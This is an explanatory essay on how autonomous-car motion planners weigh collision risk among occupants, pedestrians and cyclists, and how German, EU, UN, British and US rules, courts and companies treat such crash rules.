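Each of the five cases gives the manoeuvres and probabilities in advance. A real car has to work them out from camera, radar and laser data, and in an emergency it has only a fraction of a second. Much of this work falls to the motion planner, the software that generates possible paths, scores them and selects one. A crash rule is a small part of the scoring, and its effect depends on all the estimates used in the scoring.

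### From sensing to steering

Designs differ, but a conventional system repeats these steps for as long as the car is moving:

1. Perception software detects the objects around the car and classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a truck.
2. A prediction model estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, as a range of positions with a probability for each.
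3. The planner generates many paths that the car could physically follow, each with its own steering and speed.
4. For each path, it estimates the probability of hitting each road user and how severe the injuries would be.
5. It multiplies probability by severity, applies any weights, and adds costs for delay and discomfort.
6. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again with new sensor data.

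*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a research planner that chooses a path ten times a second, so a one-second emergency involves about ten choices. If two paths score nearly the same, small changes in the estimates could make the car begin one manoeuvre and then switch to the other, which may be worse than completing either. A designer can discourage switching by adding a penalty for changing course, but this favours whatever the car is already doing.

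To estimate severity, this planner starts with the sudden change in speed that each party would undergo. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, her speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

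H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people in vehicles and another for people on foot or on cycles. The value of c_area depends on where the impact occurs. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues defined it this way to avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But this definition is also a moral judgement, because it counts every serious injury as much as a death.

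Other researchers model the impact in more detail. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with overlapping circles for its front, middle and rear. They give each pair of circles its own severity formula, so that hitting a car's side can count as worse than hitting its rear. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) consider a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. They judge the danger to the occupants by how far the front of the car would crumple, counting anything under 59 centimetres as low risk. They judge the danger to the pedestrians by impact speed, then convert both measures to a common scale. One set of accident data they discuss covers only 108 pedestrians, and they leave out the pedestrian's age, although it affects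 survival.

### Passing a cyclist

The planner compares risks the same way when no crash is expected. Geisslinger's example is a car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left increases the risk to the occupant, because the truck is so heavy, and moving right increases the risk to the cyclist.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the weight given to the occupant's safety affects the car's position. Suppose a billion such passes would kill four cyclists and one occupant if the car always drove in the middle. Suppose also that each 20 centimetres the car moves to one side doubles the risk on that side and halves it on the other.

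| Occupant's weight (k) | Best position | Cyclists killed per billion passes | Occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm towards the truck | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 cm towards the truck | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 cm towards the cyclist | 4.9 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

In TWO CARS, where the car has only two options, raising k from 1 to 2 does not change its choice, but a car that can choose any position in its lane moves a little closer to the cyclist with every increase in k. A fleet with k = 6 that made a billion such passes a year would kill about three more cyclists and one fewer occupant annually than a fleet with equal weights. Nobody examining a single crash could tell that the weight had contributed to it.

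The planner also has to weigh safety against time. A car programmed to accept no risk of collision would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In ordinary traffic, the penalty the planner assigns to delay may therefore affect a cyclist's safety more than k does.

### An error that reverses the choice

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. It can brake in its lane, with a 0.90 probability of hitting her, or steer into a barrier, which would endanger only its occupant. The software assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 7.5 metres per second squared, but the road is damp and they achieve only 6.4. The pedestrian's injuries in the table are calculated from the harm formula, with invented constants (c₀ = 6, c₁ = 0.4 and c_area = 0) and her change in speed set equal to the impact speed.

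| | Car's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which the car would hit the pedestrian | 10 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Harm to her if hit | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Expected harm of braking in lane | 0.107 | 0.208 |
| Expected harm of steering into the barrier | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Harm-minimising choice | Brake in lane | Steer into the barrier |

An error of about 15 per cent in the braking estimate makes the estimate of harm to the pedestrian wrong by almost half, because estimated harm rises steeply with speed in this range. As a result, the car stays in its lane and causes an expected harm of 0.208 instead of 0.150. The true break-even weight is 1.39, but the car calculates it as 0.82. The difference between k = 1 and k = 1.2 is too fine for this car to measure, since both settings give the same decision in each column.

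The car would do better if its software accounted for uncertainty about the road surface. If dry and damp were treated as equally likely, braking would have an expected harm of 0.158 and hitting the barrier 0.140, so the car would steer into the barrier. This works only if the software includes a damp road as a possibility.

Random errors partly cancel out across a fleet, but an error in a shared model affects every car in the same way. Geisslinger points out, for example, that the prediction model in his own planner assigns some probability to places where a vehicle could not drive. This leaves too little probability for the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision.

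Errors can also affect some people more than others. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that current systems cannot always tell how many people are present. Suppose the planner multiplies each person's expected harm by its confidence that the object is a person. If that confidence is 0.60 for the child in TUNNEL, her expected harm falls from 0.90 to 0.54. This is less than the 0.59 that swerving would add for the occupant, so a car that weights them equally stays in its lane. The discount is reasonable if four in ten such objects turn out not to be people, but if the software is merely worse at recognising children, it gives them a lower weight without any designer having chosen to.

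### The case for braking in lane

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate, concludes that braking should be the default response in a crash. A car that swerves may hit people its sensors have missed, and other drivers may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. The software would have to estimate all these risks for swerving to be justified.

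In the barrier example, steering is better by 0.058 on the true figures. A one-in-ten chance of also hitting an undetected cyclist, with a harm of 0.6, would add 0.06 and cancel that advantage. Errors like this are more likely to make swerving look too safe than too dangerous, because an undetected person adds nothing to the planner's total.

Braking is also very effective at moderate speeds. In Pickering and Burnham's simulation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes over the last 10 metres and still hits at about 17. With the same braking, a car travelling at 12 metres per second would hit at less than 7, having lost more than two thirds of its energy, and one travelling at 10 would just stop. The fast car is also unlikely to steer clear, because it covers 10 metres in half a second. In that time, firm steering would move it sideways by roughly 60 centimetres, too little to miss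 someone in the middle of its path. This limits the number of crashes in which swerving is both possible and much better than braking.

But such crashes remain possible, and an absolute default would lead to more deaths in them. In GROUP, swerving saves an expected 2.41 lives, so hidden dangers would have to be very large to justify staying in lane. A designer could require the estimated benefit of swerving to exceed a margin. With a margin of 0.5 expected deaths, the car would stay in its lane in TUNNEL and TWO CARS, where swerving saves 0.31 and 0.16, but would still swerve in GROUP. It would also swerve in RUNNERS, where the saving is 1.60, so protecting the person on the pavement would need a separate rule. The margin could shrink as sensors improved, which fits Hölzer's recommendation to brake until cars can manage the uncertainties adequately.

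Hölzer adds that most real dilemmas would probably result from somebody's unlawful behaviour, and that it seems wrong to make law-abiding people suffer for it. This supports staying in lane in RUNNERS, but the child in TUNNEL is not responsible for the danger in the relevant sense. The argument from uncertainty is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is at fault.

### A planner with five principles

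The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich compares all the available paths by risk instead of starting from a default. It distributes risk by the same principles in every situation, including unavoidable crashes. The calculation excludes personal characteristics and gives the occupant no extra weight.

| Principle | What it does | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
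| Overall risk (the "Bayes" principle) | Adds the average of everyone's risk to the cost | Harm minimisation |
| Equality | Adds the average difference between two people's risks | None of the six |
| Worst-off | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Maximin |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people responsible for the danger | Fault-weighting |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rules out paths above a limit unless no other path is left | A limit on risk |

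The first four principles form a single cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B, J_E, J_M and J_R are the terms for overall risk, equality, the worst-off and responsibility. Each w is the weight given to a principle, whereas the weights in the earlier formula applied to people. While the car has acceptable paths, the planner also scores them on comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit or leads to a collision, it considers only risk.

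The responsibility term gives each person a number r that is at least 0 and less than 1. The planner counts only the fraction 1 − r of that person's risk, so r = 0.8 has the same effect as a fault weight of f = 0.2. For this to work, the planner has to average the discounts over all road users, as it does the risks. The preprint's formula only adds them up, which could make a responsible person's net weight negative and reward the car for endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues would assign responsibility for breaking traffic rules and for driving into someone from behind. They would also assign every motor vehicle a small amount of responsibility for its mass, much as Kauppinen holds careful drivers slightly liable.

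They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights on the principles and without the responsibility term. For comparison, they ran a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both made everyone safer than the standard one did. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, had much lower risks under the ethical one. Harm in the simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, except that harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the exception to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model.

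In his dissertation, Geisslinger examines the limit on acceptable risk separately. A car stuck behind a slow scooter overtakes it when there is no limit but stays behind when the limit is one in ten million, although nobody has programmed a minimum passing distance. Stricter limits did not always make traffic safer. Across the 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 15.2 without a limit to 12.0 with a limit of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.7 with a limit of one in a million. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles in the simulation, which followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so slowing down or stopping could cause an accident. According to the university's own account (TUM, 2023), the software had so far run only in simulation, and road tests would follow in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

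### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later paper by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The equality term can make the car choose a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose one path exposes the occupant and a pedestrian to a risk of 0.20 each, and another exposes the occupant to 0.05 and the pedestrian to 0.19. The second path is safer for both. The overall-risk term is 0.20 for the first path and 0.12 for the second, and the equality term is 0 for the first and 0.14 for the second. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and the principles have equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.20 for the first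 path and 0.26 for the second, so the car takes the first. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In GROUP, the equality term slightly favours driving into the pedestrians (0.197 against 0.200 for swerving) because five people would face a similarly high risk, but the overall-risk term easily outweighs it.

Geisslinger's dissertation defends combining principles in general terms but does not address this objection. Geisslinger argues that each principle, used alone, gives a counterintuitive answer in some scenario, and that an engineer aims to improve on existing systems without claiming a perfect solution. To set the weights, Geisslinger asked 247 volunteers to choose between distributions of risk without knowing which position they would occupy. In their choices, overall risk mattered most and equality much less. In the example with two paths, the car takes the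 safer one if the weight on equality is less than about 57 per cent of the weight on overall risk.

A lower weight on equality makes such failures rarer, but any positive weight allows some of them. A designer could prevent levelling down by discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path before applying the equality term. This would not settle conflicts in which one person gains and another loses. The averaged survey answers do not settle them either, because Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise rather than a consensus, and his volunteers were not a representative sample.

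### Whose risk the planner counts

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, make a different criticism of the Munich planner, that it estimates every risk from the car's point of view. An autonomous car in another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of her vehicle. The car may calculate that cutting in front of her is safe, but she faces more danger because she cannot anticipate the manoeuvre.

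Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). These options roughly correspond to giving outsiders no weight, giving the occupant no weight and giving both sides equal weight. In each case, keeping to the car's route and speed was also a goal. They ran 683 simulated scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 taken from recordings of an American highway. They ran each one seven times, varying how well other road users could predict the car's movements.

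Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk cost of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst total risk cost, because it put the car at much greater risk without making others consistently safer than the collective planner did. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let a vehicle pass. However, when other road users could predict its movements well, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap that it otherwise did not enter.

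Tolksdorf and colleagues compared totals using the same measure that the collective planner minimises, so that planner's result is less surprising than it looks. The altruistic planner's failure is more informative, and it counts against setting k close to zero in everyday driving. As in the Munich simulations, the other vehicles did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set other drivers' uncertainty about the car's movements by hand, because models that predict this uncertainty are still at an early stage.

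These results suggest that occupants would give up little everyday safety if cars counted everyone equally, which would make the policy easier to accept. But a buyer who accepts a tiny extra risk in everyday driving may still refuse the much larger one in TUNNEL, so the results do not settle what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. The simulations measured risk costs rather than deaths, so they cannot show how many unavoidable crashes the collective planner would prevent.

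### Rules in planners that learn

In the planners described so far, an engineer can find a weight in the code and change it. An end-to-end planner replaces most of the separate steps with a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path. Developers train it on recordings of human driving, on simulated driving with rewards and penalties, or on both. The network may contain billions of numbers, but none of them is the weight k, so an engineer can't find k and change it.

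Training can still influence how the network distributes danger between occupants and outsiders, because the ratio of the penalties for injuring each group acts as a weight. But this produces only a tendency, which is least reliable in situations that are rare in training. Recorded driving contains few unavoidable crashes, so developers would have to simulate most of them. A network that only imitates people would learn whatever drivers do when they panic. The Ethical Decision Head, a component proposed in 2026 and trained on human preferences, would confine crash behaviour to one part of the system, but the weights inside it would also be implicit.

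A more promising arrangement is to let the network generate several paths and have a separate program choose among them. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score paths by how well they respond to human reasons, such as obeying the law and keeping passengers comfortable. The method was designed for routine problems, such as what to do at an empty junction, but scoring a path does not depend on how it was generated. A program that applied k could work in the same way, and the method in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* is fast enough to supply risk figures while the car is moving. A filter based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could also reject paths without changing the network.

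The scorer needs the positions and speeds of nearby people, so the car must keep some of the perception software that an end-to-end design could otherwise omit. The scorer can also choose only among the paths it receives, so if the network in TUNNEL never proposes driving into the wall, the car will hit the child whatever value k has. A designer could add a few standard manoeuvres, such as full braking and a hard swerve to each side, to every set of proposals.

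Even without a scorer, an inspector could measure the weight that a network's behaviour implies by running the same simulated crash many times while gradually changing the risks. If the car stayed in its lane when the break-even weight was 1.6 and swerved when it was 1.8, its implied k would lie between those figures. She would then have to repeat the test at night, in rain, and with children and wheelchair users, because the implied k might differ. Hölzer points out that testing a learning system also requires a precise definition of acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet supplied. A published value of k, with a permitted range, would supply part of that definition. An inspector could then fail a car whose implied weight changed with a pedestrian's clothing.

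## What laws and companies now say

German and European rules forbid certain ways of ranking the people in danger, but they set no figure for k, so an inspector who measured a car's implied weight would have no legal limit to compare it with. British, American and United Nations rules mostly require a car to be safe overall, and leave its maker to decide who bears the danger when the car cannot protect everyone.

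### Germany's Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a commission of lawyers, philosophers and other experts to write ethical rules for automated driving. The commission, chaired by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, reported in 2017. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) traces which of the commission's rules became law.

Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, so a car may not drive its occupant into a wall to spare a deer. Under Rule 8, a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, and nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Rule 9 bans any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and states, "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." Under the same rule, general programming to reduce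 the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who help to create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who do not.

The commission's members could not agree on the reasons for Rule 9. Their report cites a ruling on hijacked airliners in which Germany's constitutional court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. It also argues that nobody knows in advance who the victims of a crash will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest of everyone, including those who later die. This is close to Gogoll and Müller's argument for harm minimisation. The commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but accepts that reducing the number of victims might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger.

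The commission clearly protects the person on the pavement in RUNNERS, but its statements conflict in TUNNEL. The occupant chose to travel by car and the child may have no part in traffic, so the car should not sacrifice the child. But the commission also denied that anyone has a duty to sacrifice herself for others, which counts against driving the occupant into the wall.

### The German act and the "Mercedes rule"

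Germany's autonomous driving act of July 2021 turned part of this into law. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not apply any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The act does not ban offsetting victims or require the system to save the larger number.

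A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to von Hugo's remarks about saving the person in the car. The text as amended in May 2026, published by Germany's justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), still contains the rule. The decree first requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone inside or outside the car. If the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside it, it may not treat the outsiders' protection as secondary to the occupants'.

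This rules out strict occupant priority in Berkey's example of the SUV, which could avoid a concrete wall only by causing a truck to hit two other people. In TUNNEL, by contrast, the occupant is nearly safe if the car stays in its lane and is in danger only if it swerves to spare the child. Read literally, the Mercedes rule does not cover that case. The decree does not require the car to swerve either, since that would endanger the occupant. The act's general duty to reduce harm favours swerving into the wall, but a maker could plausibly argue that its car may stay in lane.

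The decree also leaves unclear whether biased priority is allowed. A court could hold that any k above 1 makes outsiders' protection secondary, or that the rule forbids only always putting occupants first. Fault-weighting and incentive-weighting still seem possible, because running into the road or riding without a helmet is conduct, unlike the features the commission listed. Bargaining would be harder to defend if it gave richer people more protection, since wealth looks like a personal characteristic.

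Kirchmair mainly criticises the act for not settling whether a car should protect a larger group at the expense of a smaller one. This leaves the decision to makers, although he thinks private companies have no authority to make such life-and-death choices. He bases his alternative on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take precautions against deadly dangers. In his view, the article neither requires nor forbids programming a car to protect the larger group, but a state has to justify whichever policy it adopts. More people die if the state bans choosing by group size, but if it requires this, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. A random choice would also lead to more deaths over time.

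Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group, partly because a car compares chances of avoiding harm, whereas a state that shoots down an airliner kills its passengers for certain. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. This is a good reason to let the car take the shoulder in TWO CARS, where its occupant's risk is 0.05. It is a weaker reason in GROUP, where her risk is 0.60, and it cannot support his suggestion that the state's duty might favour the larger group even when the smaller one is almost certain to die. That suggestion depends on his other argument, that people would choose such a rule before knowing which group they would be in.

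Kirchmair also argues that if one life were worth as much as several, humanity could die out, because one person cannot reproduce alone. But someone can oppose killing one person to save five without believing that one life is worth as much as five. His practical advice is more useful. He thinks the law must contain numbers, because software needs more precise instructions than human drivers do. A maximum k would be one such number.

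### European and United Nations rules

The European Union's August 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also forbid weighting people by personal characteristics, and they state that protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". Unlike the German decree, this requirement applies whichever manoeuvre would endanger the occupant, so it covers TUNNEL.

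However, the European rule forbids a car from ranking people, whatever the outcome of the crash. In TUNNEL, a car that stays in its lane because its occupant comes first breaks the rule, but a car that always brakes in its lane may hit the child without breaking it. An inspector could tell the two apart by simulating the same crash with nobody on board. The car that puts its occupant first would then drive into the wall, while the other would still hit the child.

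Under the European rules, a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. This could mean estimating the risks to pedestrians and cyclists correctly, or giving those risks extra weight. In HELMETS, the rider without a helmet is more vulnerable, so the provision gives some support to hitting the helmeted rider, whereas incentive-weighting might recommend the opposite. Like the German act, the European rules do not mention numbers of victims. They require the car to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, which a maker could read as a reason to minimise the total risk.

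In 2020 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission declined to give a concrete solution to every dilemma. They doubted that a car could easily switch from its ordinary way of reducing risk to a special procedure for dilemmas, and they wanted the public involved in deciding such cases. The Munich planner avoids the need to switch by using the same principles in ordinary driving and in unavoidable crashes.

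United Nations Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The second requirement matches the last rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the first part of the German decree. None of these rules specifies what a car should do when avoiding one collision would cause another. The UN's vehicle regulators have also been drafting broader rules for automated driving systems.

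### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both aims concern how much harm occurs, not who suffers it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, even the cars that favoured their occupants would easily achieve both. The Act excludes none of the six families of rule, although the government could use its statement to restrict them.

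China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025. They are advice for developers, and a car does not have to meet them to be approved, so they do not by themselves make any of the six families unlawful.

In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule in the United States on dilemmas in unavoidable crashes. Arizona requires a driverless car to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping safely, if its driving system fails. That requirement does not cover a car whose system is working but which cannot avoid hitting someone. In 2016 the federal government asked makers to consider ethical questions, but it dropped the item from its guidance a year later. In 2024 the analyst Sam Abuelsamid still saw no regulation to stop a company's cars from favouring others in the same fleet.

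| Rules | What they exclude | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission (advice only) | Weights based on personal features; sacrificing uninvolved people | Harm minimisation among people already in danger; weights based on conduct |
| German act and decree | Weights based on personal features; strict occupant priority when protecting the occupant endangers outsiders | Small biases; numbers of victims; weights based on conduct |
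| European Union | Weights based on personal features; strict occupant priority | Small biases; numbers of victims; weights based on conduct |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | None of the six families | All six, if every manoeuvre endangers someone |
| Britain's 2024 Act | None of the six families | All six, subject to the safety principles |
| United States | None of the six families | All six, subject to criminal law and liability |

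### A choice made in advance

Where regulators have set no crash rule, courts may still judge a manufacturer's choice after a crash. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, uses the term "crash-optimization algorithm" for the method by which a car determines what or whom to hit. He expects society to want cars to minimise harm regardless of who is at fault. He argues that the car should make the decision, because a car that shut down when every option was harmful would still crash and probably do more damage.

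If a prosecutor charged the people who programmed such a car with killing someone, their most obvious defence would be necessity, which can protect a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Legal scholars have long discussed this defence for drivers. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could no longer stop and would kill someone whether he went left, right or straight ahead. Kohler thought the law should certainly not punish the driver for the direction he chose.

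German law may excuse a driver who kills one person to save others, because of the pressure he was under, but a programmer who makes her choice months before the crash is under no such pressure. The Ethics Commission warned that courts' judgements about drivers after a crash do not translate into instructions for software.

The American version of the defence may help the programmer more. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the offence is meant to prevent. A rule that saves lives across a fleet might pass this test. But the programmer would have to show that the rule was necessary when she wrote it, and a prosecutor could reply that slower driving would have prevented the dilemma. The Code also denies the defence to someone whose own negligence created the situation,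 if negligence is enough to prove the charge.

A prosecutor would first have to prove an offence, which is easier for some crash rules than for others. It would be hard to call a programmer reckless for choosing the rule with the lowest expected number of deaths, but much easier if her car had driven through a queue of 50 people to reduce its occupant's risk by 0.001. Criminal law might therefore deter makers from the worst applications of strict occupant priority while leaving open which moderate rule they should choose.

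A claim for damages is more likely than a prosecution. In American product liability cases, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Suppose a model of car faces TUNNEL a thousand times. If it always swerves, about 600 occupants die, nearly all of whom would have lived if it had stayed in its lane. If it always stays, about 900 children and 10 occupants die, and all the children would have lived if it had swerved. A court that considered only the person who died would find both designs defective.

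A court that compared the designs across all thousand crashes would prefer swerving, because it causes 600 deaths instead of 910. But some courts also ask what an ordinary consumer would expect from the product, and a jury may doubt that anyone expects her own car to drive her into a wall. A maker could weaken that objection by explaining the rule to buyers before the sale. This would not affect a claim by a pedestrian whom the car hit to save others.

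A new EU product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the software was defective, but not that the maker was negligent. Judges will therefore have to decide whether a crash rule can itself be a defect. If courts in different countries disagree, a firm like the one Casey describes, which programs whatever costs it least, would have a reason to vary its rule by country.

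### What companies say they do

The best-known numbers from a company come from a Google patent granted on 3 November 2015, which USPTO.report reproduces. They concern the routine decision of whether a car stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light should change lanes to get a better view. The patent describes how the software could decide whether the view is worth the risk of changing lanes.

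The car multiplies the seriousness of each possible bad event, its "risk magnitude", by its probability.

| Possible event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.5 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 3 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01 per cent | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001 per cent | 1 |
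| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10 per cent | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25 per cent | 0.5 |

These penalties add up to 8. If knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the car's chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, the move gains 30 points. The score is then 22, and the car changes lanes if that exceeds its threshold. If the car's route included a right turn at the light, the move would add a penalty of 50, and the score would fall to −28.

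In Google's patent, hitting a pedestrian has five times the magnitude of a collision with an oncoming vehicle. This does not establish that Google valued a pedestrian five times as highly as its own passenger, because each magnitude combines the severity of an injury with any weight given to the victim. The figures are compatible with equal weights if a head-on crash is one fifth as likely to kill the occupant as the other crash is to kill the pedestrian. According to road.cc, which cited the trade paper Automotive News, Google used the figures only to demonstrate how the algorithm works. The patent is evidence that engineers can write such priorities as numbers, but it is not evidence that any Google car used these figures.

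Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has described priorities mainly between people and animals. In a Wall Street Journal interview reported in Berk (2024), *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, David Margines, a director of product management at the company, said that its cars manoeuvre to avoid large animals, with the priority of reducing the potential for human injury. For a chipmunk or a bird, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. This is compatible with the German commission's Rule 7, but it does not explain how the cars would choose between a passenger and a pedestrian.

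Servan (2026), in *Waymo invente un "conducteur humain virtuel" pour tester ses voitures autonomes*, reports that Waymo has built a computer model of a careful human driver and compares its cars' responses with the model's. Britain's Act uses a similar standard. This comparison can show whether a car brakes early enough, but not whether it chooses correctly between two victims, because careful drivers have no settled rule for that choice.

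Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye told Berk that cars should treat one another equally, whoever owns them. This would rule out a fleet whose cars spare only others of the same make. German and European law may allow such a fleet, since the make of a car is hardly a personal characteristic. Shalev-Shwartz also said that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99 per cent of the moral questions about autonomous vehicles, and that Mobileye could make a sports car drive more aggressively than a minivan. The buyer of a sports car could then expose pedestrians to more danger on every trip without any change to the crash rule.

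Chris Gerdes told Stanford HAI that his work with Ford began with the company's policy of always following the law. His team asked whether the policy applied to automated driving and when a car might ethically break a traffic rule. They studied the traffic code, appeal decisions and jury instructions, and concluded that drivers owe other road users a duty of care and may depart from the code only when necessary to avoid a collision. An automated car is therefore not allowed to speed just because the drivers around it do.

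In practice, this duty means meeting engineering requirements such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a prudent speed. In 2023 Ford was using the work to develop requirements for its automated vehicles. Gerdes refuses to draw third parties into a conflict, a position that closely resembles the German decree, which requires the car to swerve only if doing so endangers nobody. He adds that a maker whose car would take one life to save five would probably face significant liability, because nothing in the social contract around driving justifies that trade.

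His approach helps companies because they can defend each manoeuvre by pointing to an existing legal duty. But those duties developed for human drivers, who could not compare risks in half a second. Gerdes considers this practically impossible for a car too. In simulation, however, the Munich planner compares risks ten times a second, although its estimates may be poor. The case for following existing duties is therefore strongest while those estimates remain unreliable.

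### Whether the dilemmas arise

Many people in the industry think a car will almost never have to choose between victims. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's car, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Yikes* (2016). He had never read of a fatal or serious crash in which a driver had no escape but could choose whom to hit, and he guessed that such crashes happened once in hundreds of billions of miles of driving. Autonomous cars should face even fewer, because they have two braking systems, know where the crossings are and slow down for blind corners. Templeton also expected companies to keep their cars within their right of way, since deliberately killing someone on a pavement could ruin a firm even if doing so saved several school buses full of children.

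He therefore objected to holding up the technology while people argued about dilemmas. Road crashes killed about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If there were one dilemma for every 1,000 of these deaths, and the right choice always saved one life, a perfect crash rule would save 1,200 lives a year. If autonomous cars halved road deaths, they would save about 1,640 lives a day, so delaying them by one day would lose more lives than a perfect rule could save in a year.

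This is a convincing argument against delay, but not against choosing a rule, because a maker can adopt a simple default at once and improve it later, roughly as Templeton recommended. Some of his other objections are also weaker now. In 2016 he thought it very hard for a car to count pedestrians or recognise a motorcyclist's helmet, but perception has improved greatly since then. The argument also does not apply to ordinary driving, where a car distributes small risks each time it passes a cyclist.

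Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further and calls the trolley problem a myth, because an autonomous car should in theory never face an accident it cannot prevent. Goodall describes a counterexample in which a car is boxed in at a red light.

The Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school, is a real example of an unavoidable crash, at least in the last moments before impact. Waymo said the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph. At a hard braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, that takes about 0.7 seconds and less than 4 metres. Firm steering could have moved the car about 1.2 metres sideways in that time, but a tyre cannot brake and steer at full strength at the same time.

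Braking removed about seven eighths of the car's energy. Nothing in the published account suggests that the car had to choose between the child and anyone else. The crash therefore fits Templeton's claim that dilemmas are rare, but contradicts Twohig's claim. If a cyclist had been beside the car, swerving could have created a dilemma within the same 0.7 seconds. The car could have made either kind of crash less likely by approaching the school more slowly.

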